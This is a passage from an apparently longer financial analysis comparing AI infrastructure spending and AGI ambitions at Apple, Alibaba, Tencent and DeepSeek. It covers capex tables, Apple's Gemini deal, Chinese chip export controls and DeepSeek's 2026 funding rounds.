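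Demand explains Amazon's budget well, and most of Microsoft's. It explains less of Alphabet's, which probably also reflects the need to defend Search and DeepMind's long-standing ambition to build AGI. A slump in orders would show the companies' motives more clearly than any statement to investors. A company that only followed demand would stop buying chips and rent out its spare ones for whatever it could get, while one that was also trying to build AGI would give many of them to its own researchers. Google DeepMind would probably be the first laboratory to benefit.

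## Apple: a rich company that spends little on AI infrastructure

Apple's operations produced $145.1 billion of cash in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, not far short of Amazon's $168.3 billion over the same months. Apple spent about $9 billion on capex that year, an amount Amazon now spends in 11 days. Apple has no cloud customers waiting for capacity and has not made AGI a company goal. It is the clearest business-first case among the technology giants because it could have paid for a programme the size of Meta's out of one year's cash.

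### Where Apple's cash goes

Apple (2026) announced record revenue of $479 billion for the year. Its free cash flow rose 38% to $136.1 billion, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). Apple's capital expenditure is its cash from operations minus this free cash flow.

| Billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
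| Revenue | 416.2 | 478.8 |
| Cash from operations | 111.5 | 145.1 |
| Capex | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| Capital intensity | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Free cash flow | 98.8 | 136.1 |
| Research spending | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Share buybacks | 90.7 | 86.4 |

Apple's capex fell by 29% in a year when the other tech giants roughly doubled theirs. Apple had expected it to rise to $14.3 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the start of the year. Not all of the $9 billion in capex is for AI, because it also covers shops, offices and the tools that suppliers use to make Apple's products.

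Apple's announcements make its spending on AI infrastructure look much larger than it is. In 2025 it promised to spend $600 billion in the United States over four years, or $150 billion a year, but that total includes purchases from suppliers, salaries and television productions as well as data centres.

Apple gave most of its cash to shareholders. It paid $15.7 billion in dividends, according to *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026), which brought the total with buybacks to about $102 billion. At that rate, these payments would cover OpenAI's expected cash shortfall to 2030 in less than three years. If Apple had spent all the buyback money on data centres instead, its capital intensity would have been 20%, only half of Alphabet's.

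### How Apple offers AI without building much

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and the other Apple Intelligence features use small models on the phone or computer for simple jobs such as summarising a notification. In 2025 the main model had about 3 billion parameters, few enough to fit in a phone's memory. Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers that Apple builds around its own chips and that delete a user's data after answering. Since late 2024, Siri has also been able to pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees.

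Running a model on a customer's device costs Apple very little, because the customer has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity. OpenAI, by contrast, pays for computing every time somebody asks ChatGPT a question.

Apple rents some of its computing power. It trained the server model it described in 2024 on 8,192 of Google's TPUs, so it relied on Google's chips well before it relied on Google's models. Because Apple rents, its capex understates how much computing power it uses, as Alder's did. But Apple cannot be spending as much on rent as Meta spends on infrastructure, because rent reduces cash from operations, and Apple's cash from operations rose by 30%.

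Some of the cost appears in Apple's profit margins instead. In *He admit it!* (Snell, 2026), a summary of Apple's November earnings call, chief financial officer Kevan Parekh explains that Apple will count the cloud costs of its new assistant, Siri AI, as a cost of its services business. Apple will also record part of each device's price as revenue over the device's life rather than at the sale. For example, if Apple assigned $20 of a $1,000 phone to four years of Siri AI, it would record $980 at the sale and $5 in each of the following four years. Heavy users can get a higher daily limit on cloud features by subscribing to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan. Apple's costs therefore grow mainly when people use the assistant, and some users pay extra.

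### The agreements with Google and Alibaba

Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement on 12 January 2026. Apple is basing the next generation of its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new Apple models support a more personal Siri. The companies said that Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute, so users deal with Siri and Apple decides what Google can see.

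Apple and Google did not publish a price. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, and TBPN Digest's *John Ternus emerges as front-runner to replace Tim Cook as Apple CEO* (2026) also describes a $1 billion deal. If that is right, the fee is about 0.2% of Apple's revenue. According to Bloomberg, Apple considered Anthropic's models and thought they were better, but Google's offer made more financial sense. A company racing to build the most capable AI would be unlikely to choose its main model for financial reasons.

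Apple needs a different supplier in China, where regulators must approve AI models before companies offer them to the public and where Google's and OpenAI's services are not available. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that iPhones sold in China would use Alibaba's AI, whose main models are called Qwen. At the end of that year, Apple was still waiting for approval to launch its AI features there. The companies have not published a price for this agreement either.

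### Why models might become interchangeable

Apple can defend its low spending by arguing that models will become cheap and interchangeable, while devices and customers will remain scarce. If several developers can make a model good enough for Siri, they have to compete on price to supply it. Apple can switch suppliers without asking its customers to change anything, because they talk to Siri and may not know which model it uses. Developers cannot easily reach iPhone users without Apple. More than 2.5 billion Apple devices were in use at the start of 2026.

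The Nightly's *Apple’s new boss John Ternus needs to restore its magic* finds the same assumption behind Apple's choice of John Ternus, a hardware engineer, to succeed Tim Cook as chief executive. *Apple’s Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which one analyst says that Apple's "tepid approach" to infrastructure preserved its cash flow, and that partnerships could improve its AI without the risks its peers are taking.

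Google's payments to Apple are good evidence that customers are scarce. In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in the Safari browser, according to evidence in a US antitrust case. Google therefore paid about 20 times as much to reach Apple's customers as it reportedly later charged Apple for Gemini, one of the world's best models.

The argument holds as long as several models are better than a phone assistant needs, even if they aren't equally good. Apple can also afford to be wrong about prices, because if Google charged ten times as much, the fee would still be only about 2% of Apple's revenue.

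### The Siri delays and dependence on rivals

Google also makes Android, which competes with the iPhone, so restricted access to Google's models is probably a bigger danger for Apple than their price. Google could keep its best models for Android phones or give them to Apple six months late. Apple could turn to OpenAI, but OpenAI also wants Apple's customers and is working on its own devices with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief. Anthropic doesn't have a competing phone, but it has had more demand than it can serve.

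Apple also failed to build the more personal Siri it had announced in June 2024. It advertised the feature with that year's iPhones, then postponed it in March 2025. The Gemini agreement followed ten months later, so Apple may not have planned to depend on a rival. Its low spending, which executives later presented as discipline, could be partly the result of this failure.

Losing staff made it harder for Apple to recover. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's foundation models, left for Meta in July 2025 for a package reportedly worth more than $200 million. John Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, lost responsibility for Siri that spring, and Apple announced in December that he would retire. The Nightly reports that Apple then suspended work on its own foundation models. Apple still puts its name on the models in its products, so this probably means it now adapts Gemini instead of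 training the largest models from scratch.

Apple can rent chips again within months if it changes its mind, but rebuilding a team that knows how to train a frontier model would take longer. Meta needed 18 months to recover from Llama 4, despite spending heavily on recruitment. Apple has enough cash to try the same approach, but it would start with fewer chips than Meta did.

### What happened in 2026

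Apple kept its customers while they waited for its new assistant, Siri AI. iPhone revenue rose 21% in fiscal 2026 to $254.1 billion, according to Evans, and most of those sales came before the assistant was available. Apple introduced it in June 2026 and was still extending it to more customers in November. In Greater China, revenue rose 38% in the last quarter of 2025, when Apple's AI features were not available there, and 28% over the full fiscal year.

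These sales support the view that the device is scarce. They are weaker evidence about whether Apple needs good AI of its own, because iPhone owners could install ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and ignore Siri. People also replace their phones only every few years, and higher prices account for some of the growth. If customers start choosing phones for their AI, Apple might not see it in its sales for several years.

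The growth of other companies' AI apps helps Apple sell iPhones, and Apple takes a commission on subscriptions that people buy through its App Store. But someone who asks ChatGPT or Meta's Muse to book a flight isn't using Siri, and may not need the airline's app or a Safari search. Apple would still sell the phone but lose some of the income it earns as an intermediary. Its services revenue grew by almost 10% in the September quarter, the slowest rate in three years. Snell thinks exchange rates were a major reason, so the slowdown is not yet good evidence that AI is drawing customers away.

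The evidence on whether models are interchangeable differs by buyer. Anthropic's sales show that the market for the best models has been booming, even though cheaper models were available. Programmers and banks evidently think some models are worth much more than others. Phone users mostly ask for easier things, and Apple was able to choose a model partly on price, which is what we would expect if its argument is right. But this could change as assistants begin to spend money and act on a user's behalf. An assistant that books the right flight 99% of the time is much more useful than one that does so 90% of the time, and if only one developer could supply the better assistant, it could charge Apple a great deal or refuse to sell.

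Apple's dependence on Google has caused no obvious harm so far. This is only weak reassurance, because the agreement is less than a year old and Google has a valuable search business with Apple to protect.

Apple spends little on data centres, but the AI boom still raises its costs because AI servers and phones compete for the same memory. Apple raised its prices in 2026, but its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of products and services) still fell from 50% in the June quarter to 47.9% in the September quarter. Apple forecasts 45% to 46% for the December quarter. Snell attributes the expected drop to memory prices, while Evans also mentions the cost of rolling out Siri AI. On a full year's revenue, a fall from 50% to 45.5% would cost Apple about $22 billion, more than twice what it spent on capex.

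### Whether low capex means low ambition

Apple's research budget rose by $11.2 billion, more than its entire capex. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s annual R&D spending surges 32% to record $45.77 billion* (2026) notes that research now takes about 9.6% of revenue, up from 8.3% a year earlier. In April, Parekh said that AI investment was in addition to the product spending Apple had already planned.

Apple doesn't publish how much of its research budget is for AI, but the budget's increase gives a rough idea of how much AI spending has grown. If research spending had grown in line with revenue, it would have reached $39.8 billion, $6 billion less than the actual figure. If it had grown by 10%, as it did the year before, it would have been about $7.7 billion less than the actual figure. Even if the whole difference went to AI, it would be smaller than the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on research computing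 in half a year. Apple's total AI spending is larger than the difference because it already had an AI budget before the increase, but the research budget also funds many other projects, including chips, a folding iPhone and new devices for the home.

Apple's research spending has also stopped growing for now. It spent $11.73 billion in the September quarter, only $1 million more than in the June quarter. A company that thought it was in a race to AGI would probably have kept accelerating its spending, as the others did.

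Ternus, who became chief executive on 1 September 2026, has talked about AI mainly as a way to improve Apple's products. At his first keynote that month, he described the ideal AI device and said it was the iPhone, according to *Apple's ideal AI device turns out to be the iPhone* (Popa, 2026). When he announced Apple's results in November, he called its new products "our most ambitious lineup yet" and listed phones, home devices and a touchscreen Mac before mentioning Siri AI. MacDailyNews' *Apple CEO John Ternus criticized for delivering scripted first earnings call* (2026) relays a complaint that he told investors little about his philosophy. But he had described his approach before taking the job, in an interview quoted in Inside Retail's *Can product man John Ternus steer Apple through the AI age*. "We never think about shipping a technology," he said, explaining that Apple thinks about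 how technology can help it make products.

Nothing Apple has said or paid for suggests that it is trying to build AGI. It buys its most important model from a competitor, gives its spare cash to shareholders and has a chief executive who judges AI by what it does for the iPhone. Its low capex fits this evidence but would be poor evidence on its own, because Safe Superintelligence also owns few data centres and is trying to build superintelligence. Apple is ambitious about its products, and its research budget shows that it expects AI to matter to them.

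Apple is therefore betting against Zuckerberg's claim that arriving late would be disastrous. If several suppliers keep offering frontier models, Apple can wait, buy what it needs and keep more than $100 billion a year. If one company reaches superintelligence first and keeps it to itself, Apple would have no comparable model. Unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Apple also has no known large stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would not own part of a likely winner.

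## Alibaba and Tencent: Chinese giants short of chips

Alibaba, whose Qwen models are due to power Apple's AI features in China from December 2026, has much greater ambitions for AI than Apple does. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Tencent, which owns the messaging and payments app WeChat, has talked mostly about improving its own products. It invested with little urgency in 2025, but a year later it was spending more than Alibaba.

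US export controls stop Alibaba and Tencent from freely buying the best AI chips. Low AI spending by a rich American company is usually a choice, but a rich Chinese company may want to spend more and be unable to get the chips, so its capex is a less reliable guide to its ambition.

### Eddie Wu's three stages

Alibaba runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and China's largest cloud business. In February 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was the company's first objective, and gave a commercial reason. Wages make up about half of world output, he argued, so AI that could do most human work might become the world's largest industry. A company that accepts this argument could pursue AGI for profit alone. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so 1% of wages would be about $550 billion a year.

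Wu went further that September at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. He called AGI a certainty but only a starting point, and described three stages on the way to superintelligence:

1. AI learns from people. Models absorb the world's written knowledge and develop general abilities.
2. AI assists people. It uses tools, writes software and carries out tasks. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
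3. AI surpasses people. It learns directly from raw data about the physical world, without relying on what people have written down, and improves itself.

Wu gave no date for the third stage and did not say how to recognise it, so his plan is harder to check than OpenAI's target of automating research by 2028. But he did predict that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

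Wu also used the speech to sell Alibaba's cloud services. He expected the world to end up with only five or six very large cloud platforms, and wanted Alibaba to run one of them. Alibaba (2025), the company's summary of the conference for an international audience, does not mention superintelligence. It quotes Wu describing Alibaba Cloud as a "full-stack AI service provider", meaning it supplies everything from chips to finished applications.

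Alibaba also gives away some of its best models. In August 2026 it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship at the time. As a cloud company, Alibaba has a good reason to do this, because developers who build on Qwen may rent its servers to run it. A company hoping to reach superintelligence first would be reluctant to help its competitors this way.

### The plan for 380 billion yuan

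In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. At the September conference it said it would spend more than that. The plan was very large for a private Chinese company, but Alphabet spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Alibaba is ahead of schedule on its three-year investment plan. Its capex in the first six quarters came to more than 244 billion yuan, or 64% of the planned total, according to 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*. At the average pace of the last two quarters, it would spend the rest by about May 2027, nine months early. The true figure for AI is probably a little lower, since the 244 billion yuan includes all of Alibaba's capex.

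Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan ($10.0 billion) in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the September quarter. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) attributes the high June figure partly to the timing of purchases and to more expensive chip components, so the drop does not mean that Alibaba was losing interest. The company was also buying more ordinary processors because it expected customers to run more AI agents.

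Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion yuan ($6.6 billion) in the June quarter and minus 34.5 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in the September quarter. It was already negative a year earlier, when a price war in food delivery cost the company about 35 billion yuan in one quarter. Alibaba has since cut its delivery losses sharply and moved much of the money into data centres.

In August 2026 Alibaba also sold new shares for HK$80 billion ($10 billion), all of it for AI and mainly for infrastructure, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. At the end of September it had about 488 billion yuan ($73 billion) in cash and other liquid investments. That would cover more than three years of outflows at the September quarter's rate, so Alibaba is more likely to run short of chips than of money.

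### What Alibaba earns from AI

Wu says that investment in AI computing power can pay for itself within three years. Alibaba's cloud and chip businesses earned 8.8 billion yuan after depreciation in the September quarter, up from 4.0 billion yuan a year earlier. At an annual rate, the increase is about 19 billion yuan on roughly 174 billion yuan of capex over the 12 months, or 11 fen for each yuan. The same rough measure gave 16 to 18 cents on the dollar for Amazon's cloud and 19 cents for Google's.

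If the equipment lasts five years, depreciation is another 20 fen a year for each yuan invested. The investment would then bring in 31 fen of cash a year and pay for itself in a little over three years, close to what Wu says.

The calculation leaves out the division that makes Qwen's models and apps. Its quarterly loss grew from 3.4 billion to 10.5 billion yuan ($1.6 billion), partly because the Qwen app costs so much to run. The loss grew by more than the cloud division's profit did, so the two divisions together went from a small profit to a loss. Revenue from customers can justify much of the cloud division's budget, but the Qwen division still depends on profits from shopping. Wu can defend its losses either as the early cost of a new product or as a step towards his third stage.

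### Tencent's cautious 2025

Tencent makes most of its money from games, advertising and payments. In March 2025 it told investors that capital spending would be a "low teens" percentage of revenue that year. Analysts took this to mean about 90 billion yuan ($12.6 billion), 17% more than in 2024, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*.

Tencent missed even that modest target. In the third quarter its capex fell by 24% to 13.0 billion yuan, while Alibaba's was 31.5 billion. Tencent's total for the year was about 79 billion yuan ($11.5 billion). Its president, Martin Lau, told reporters in March 2026 that this was below internal expectations because the company had trouble getting advanced chips (Mo and Kim, 2026).

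Lau had sounded more relaxed in November 2025, when an analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too timidly. He said Tencent had enough graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, for its own needs. The shortage affected its cloud customers, because Tencent served itself first. He said its cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips, according to TMTPost.

### Tencent's jump in 2026

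Tencent's capex reached 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 527% from a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026). The 527% increase is misleadingly high because capex was unusually low in the third quarter of 2025. Over the first nine months of 2026, capex rose by 179% to 166.2 billion yuan ($24.8 billion).

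The table converts both companies' figures at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 40.5 | 30.9 |
| Cash from operations | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Capex | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| Capex a year earlier | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Capital intensity | 19% | 39% |
| Capital intensity a year earlier | 13% | 7% |
| Free cash flow | −5.1 | −10.3 |

Tencent's capital intensity is now almost the same as Alphabet's, and the table leaves out a large part of Tencent's spending. In the third quarter, Tencent also prepaid about 86 billion yuan ($12.8 billion) for computing power. 李 (2026) reports in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* that Tencent deducted these prepayments from its operating cash flow, which is why its operations appear to have produced only 2.6 billion yuan. It then paid 65.1 billion yuan for capex, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion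 for leases, leaving free cash flow of minus 69.1 billion yuan.

Without the prepayments, free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan, so Tencent can argue that its ordinary business still funds itself. But prepayments and capex payments together came to about 151 billion yuan, or 73% of the quarter's revenue. In three months Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion yuan of net debt, according to 郑 (2026), in *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*.

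AI is also reducing Tencent's profit. Its adjusted operating profit fell by 6% to 68.1 billion yuan in the quarter. Without its new AI products, it would have risen by 8% to 83.3 billion yuan. The products include the Hy models, the chatbot Yuanbao, the office agent WorkBuddy and the WeChat assistant Xiaowei. They reduced profit by 15.2 billion yuan ($2.3 billion), or about $9 billion at an annual rate. WorkBuddy, the most successful commercially, has annualised revenue of just over $500 million.

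Tencent expects its capex payments to stay near their peak through 2027, while the prepayments decline. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* reports that Lau expects a marked improvement in 2028, when Tencent will still be using the infrastructure it is building now. He also expects equipment prices to fall substantially that year. The expected price drop is a reason to wait, so Tencent must think that waiting would hurt it more than paying today's prices.

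### Whether Tencent was cautious by choice

Lau's two explanations for 2025 are compatible, because Tencent could have had enough chips for its own modest plans but too few to rent out. But he also had a reason to give each answer when he did. In November he was reassuring analysts who feared that Tencent was falling behind, and in March he was explaining why it had missed its target.

Tencent's low spending target is the best evidence that it chose to be cautious. Alibaba planned to spend an average of 127 billion yuan a year, 48 billion more than Tencent actually spent. If Tencent had spent the 90 billion yuan that analysts expected, its capex would have been about 11 billion yuan higher, so the missed target explains less than a quarter of the difference. Tencent had never planned to spend the rest. It may have set a low target because it already expected chips to be scarce, but Alibaba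 faced the same export controls and planned to spend much more.

ByteDance is the private company behind TikTok and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that it spent about 150 billion yuan on capex that year, nearly twice as much as Tencent, and planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, including 85 billion on AI chips. That budget predates most of 2026's price rises, so spending may well be higher. ByteDance has a long-term AGI research programme called Seed Edge, and it also sells cloud services and runs popular apps that need a lot of computing power. It does not publish accounts as Tencent and Alibaba do, so outsiders can easily misjudge it. In late 2025 KrASIA grouped it with Tencent as one of the more restrained investors.

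Tencent also had less to fear from waiting. KrASIA points out that WeChat protects its business, while Alibaba's share of Chinese online shopping fell from about 85% in 2015 to less than 40% in 2024. Alibaba needed a new source of growth and already had the largest cloud business in China. Tencent's founder, Ma Huateng, said in 2023 that producing the light bulb a month earlier would not matter much in the long run. In November 2026 Lau admitted that, before releasing the Hy models, Tencent had not been sure it could make a valuable model at all, which gave it a good reason to hold back even if it could get the chips.

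Some evidence still suggests a shortage. In 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and later allowed them again. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. These changes would have made it very hard for a company to plan a year's chip orders. Tencent's cloud business also had customers it could not serve, so Tencent probably would have bought more chips if it could.

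The chip shortage is probably much of the reason Tencent missed its target, but Tencent chose to set the target low. By November 2026, its management was calling AI a matter of "life and death" and asking every core business to start again as if it were a new company. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) also reports that Lau expects Xiaowei to become as powerful as Meta's Muse and to serve everyone on WeChat.

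Tencent is acting with much more urgency, but its strategy is still mainly business-first. It has increased its capex more than sixfold without adopting AGI as its goal. It is defending WeChat against assistants that could take over searching, shopping and booking, much as Google is defending Search. It also cuts back on products that disappoint. It spent 1 billion yuan promoting its chatbot Yuanbao over the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, then reduced its spending on it.

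### Where Tencent found the computing power

Tencent has not published a list of its chip suppliers, but it has at least two sources. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, says the company keeps adding capacity from Chinese suppliers and that Chinese chips now run its models far better than it expected a year ago. This partly supports the shortage explanation, because chips that were a poor substitute in 2025 had become useful by 2026.

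Tencent also uses foreign chips outside China. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had gained access to about 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import into China, at an Osaka data centre run by the Japanese company Datasection. The prepayments suggest that renting became more important in 2026. Tencent counted them in operating cash flow, as companies do with rent, so much of the 86 billion yuan probably went on rented computing power.

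Some of the equipment Tencent owns could also be from Nvidia. In December 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved customers in China. Higher prices also account for part of the rise in capex. But even if prices had doubled, Tencent would have bought about three times as much equipment in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

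### The US rule on overseas data centres

For years, export controls covered the sale of advanced chips to China but left companies in other countries largely free to rent them to Chinese customers. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia chips and let Tencent train a model on them over the internet, without the chips ever entering China.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a rule to close this gap. It took effect on 19 November and applies to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) describes how it works:

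- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a US licence to obtain advanced AI chips or servers if it may supply computing power to companies in China or other restricted countries.
- A data centre that already serves such companies has 90 days to get a licence, which gives it until about the middle of February 2027.

The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants. If it refuses most of them, the owner of the Malaysian data centre will have to choose between keeping its Chinese customers and getting new chips. Many owners would probably choose the chips, because they could rent them to other customers. Tencent could then have to recover money it had paid in advance, although it has not said how much of its prepaid capacity is abroad.

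Lau said that the restrictions had reduced the computing power available to Tencent, whether it rents that power or builds its own. He expects them to affect training most and possibly delay Tencent's next model. A developer trains a large model by linking thousands of chips that exchange data constantly for weeks, so slow chips or connections delay the whole job. The work of answering users' questions can be divided among many smaller groups of chips.

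A model's design can also make weaker chips more useful. Tencent's Hy4 flash has 224 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, which greatly reduces the calculation needed for each word. Mitchell says the models behind WorkBuddy and Tencent's cloud service can run on Chinese chips, so he does not expect the restrictions to disrupt cloud growth. If he and Lau are right, the rule will slow Tencent's research more than its sales, which would hurt a company racing to AGI more than one that mainly wants a good assistant for WeChat.

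### Alibaba's target of 20 gigawatts

On 19 November Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower its overall investment plan and its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. He called this a preliminary assessment and blamed changes in computing policy around the world. He also set a target of 30% to 45% for cloud growth in the fiscal year starting in April 2027, down from about 50%. He still expects demand to exceed supply for several years.

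The target was already very ambitious. At Amodei's estimate of roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion. At its mid-2026 rate of $35 billion a year, Alibaba would need nearly 29 years to spend that much, or more than 14 if a gigawatt cost half as much. These figures are too high because Alibaba already has some of the capacity and could lease more, but it would clearly have to spend much faster to reach the target in a reasonable time.

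饶 reports that Wu expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to be positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba would struggle to reach 20 gigawatts on that schedule unless chips become far cheaper or other companies pay for many of the data centres. A lower target might therefore change little about what Alibaba builds in the next two years.

Wu has kept another target, for $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030 with a margin of at least 20%. Alibaba's annualized recurring revenue from those customers was about $22 billion in the September quarter, so it would have to grow by nearly 50% a year. If growth slows to between 30% and 45% in the next fiscal year, it will have to be faster afterwards. Wu expects growth to exceed 50% again in the second half of 2028, once Alibaba has enough of its own chips.

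### Alibaba's turn to its own chips

Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, designs the Zhenwu AI processors, which more than 650 outside customers use through Alibaba's cloud. Its M890 chip is now available on a large scale. T-Head plans to start mass-producing the V900, which has three times the M890's computing performance, in early 2027 and to follow it with the J900 in 2028.

Chinese developers have usually trained their models on foreign chips and run the trained models on Chinese ones, but Alibaba is now training its next Qwen model on T-Head's chips. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports that Wu expects these chips to fully support the largest-scale training by the first quarter of 2027. After 2027, he expects T-Head to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips. Alibaba would then depend much less on US licences and, like Google with its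 TPUs, would avoid paying another chip designer's profit margin.

Wu's schedule still leaves a gap, because the new US rule could reduce foreign supply from February 2027 and Alibaba does not expect large clusters of V900 chips to be available to customers until the second quarter. Increasing production will take longer. T-Head also needs factories to make its designs, and export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. T-Head has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, which could help pay for expansion but would not ease those restrictions. The Japanese bank Mizuho expects the rule to delay Alibaba's cloud growth but not to change the case for investing in it, and thinks scarcity could support prices, according to 凤凰网.

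How Alibaba uses its new chips may be better evidence of its ambition than how many it buys. Wu plans to give Alibaba's own model development and a few close partners priority for T-Head's best chips, while other paying customers wait for capacity. Keeping scarce chips for research is fairly good evidence of a transformative goal, and better evidence than a speech about superintelligence. But Alibaba sells access to the models it trains, so it might make the same choice if it only wanted a better Qwen for its cloud business.

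## DeepSeek and other Chinese start-ups: large goals on small budgets

When chips run short, Alibaba has to choose between its researchers and its cloud customers. DeepSeek, a start-up also based in Hangzhou, had few customers competing with its researchers for chips. Its revenue in 2025 was roughly 47 million yuan ($7 million), about as much as OpenAI took in every five hours. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, nevertheless wants to build AGI and has said so since he started the company.

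### What Liang Wenfeng wants

Liang made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade shares. In 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interviewer asked why such a fund would want to build large AI models. Liang replied that he had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because the models had no direct connection to finance. He said AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could try next, and that it would be difficult to find a commercial reason for it.

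A year later, Liang told the same outlet that the goal was "advancing the technological frontier" rather than quick profits, as Fortune (2025) reports. In that interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates, he also said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. He explained that its problem was the US ban on selling advanced chips to China and had never been money.

In May 2026 Liang spoke for almost four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first funding round, and a transcript leaked in July. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and Liang has not confirmed it, so some of the numbers may be wrong. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of DeepSeek's investors vouched for the transcript. In it, Liang calls DeepSeek's consumer and business products by-products of its work on AGI, and he refuses to work on video generation because it is not on the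 main path. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that DeepSeek once considered shutting down its consumer products because it put so little effort into them.

Liang thinks the next step towards AGI is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends, but he admits that nobody has found a method that works. In the translation published by The Low Down, he says the first purpose of each new model is to help DeepSeek build the next one. Anthropic also hopes to speed up its research this way. OpenAI and Anthropic often talk about the dangers of AGI, but ChinaTalk found no mention of them in Liang's four hours of remarks.

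Liang had a financial reason to mention AGI, because some investors value model developers by their chance of reaching it, according to 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026). DeepSeek's response to its most successful launch is better evidence that he is serious about AGI. When its reasoning model, R1, brought in many new users in early 2025, the company made little attempt to keep them or make money from them, as a company that put business first would very likely have done.

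### How High-Flyer paid, and why it no longer could

High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US restricted their sale to China in 2022. According to Fortune, one of Liang's business partners recalled that Liang "couldn't articulate his vision" for the cluster beyond saying it would change the game. DeepSeek therefore started with chips that most Chinese start-ups could no longer buy, and its owner did not need it to make money.

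The High-Flyer fund could afford DeepSeek's spending for a while. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported an estimate that the fund might have earned more than $700 million in 2025, while DeepSeek spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($170 million) on chips and rented servers that year. But DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍*. That was more than twice the fund's estimated 2025 income.

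Liang once promised "no financing, no listing, no commercialisation", according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, but he raised money twice in 2026. The table combines figures from 华尔街见闻, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* and 杨's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
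| Valuation | 368 billion yuan ($54 billion) before the new money | 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion) |
| From Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| From the battery maker CATL and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| Share from state investors | 2% | 27% |

Liang himself put in 20 billion yuan of the first funding round. 钛媒体 reports that nearly all the other investors had to give up their votes and promise to hold their shares for five years. This left Liang with all of the voting rights, compared with Zuckerberg's 60.6% at Meta.

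He told investors that the one thing he would not compromise on was keeping his team together, and that the funding had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving. DeepSeek has hired a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse as chief financial officer. It is preparing to list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

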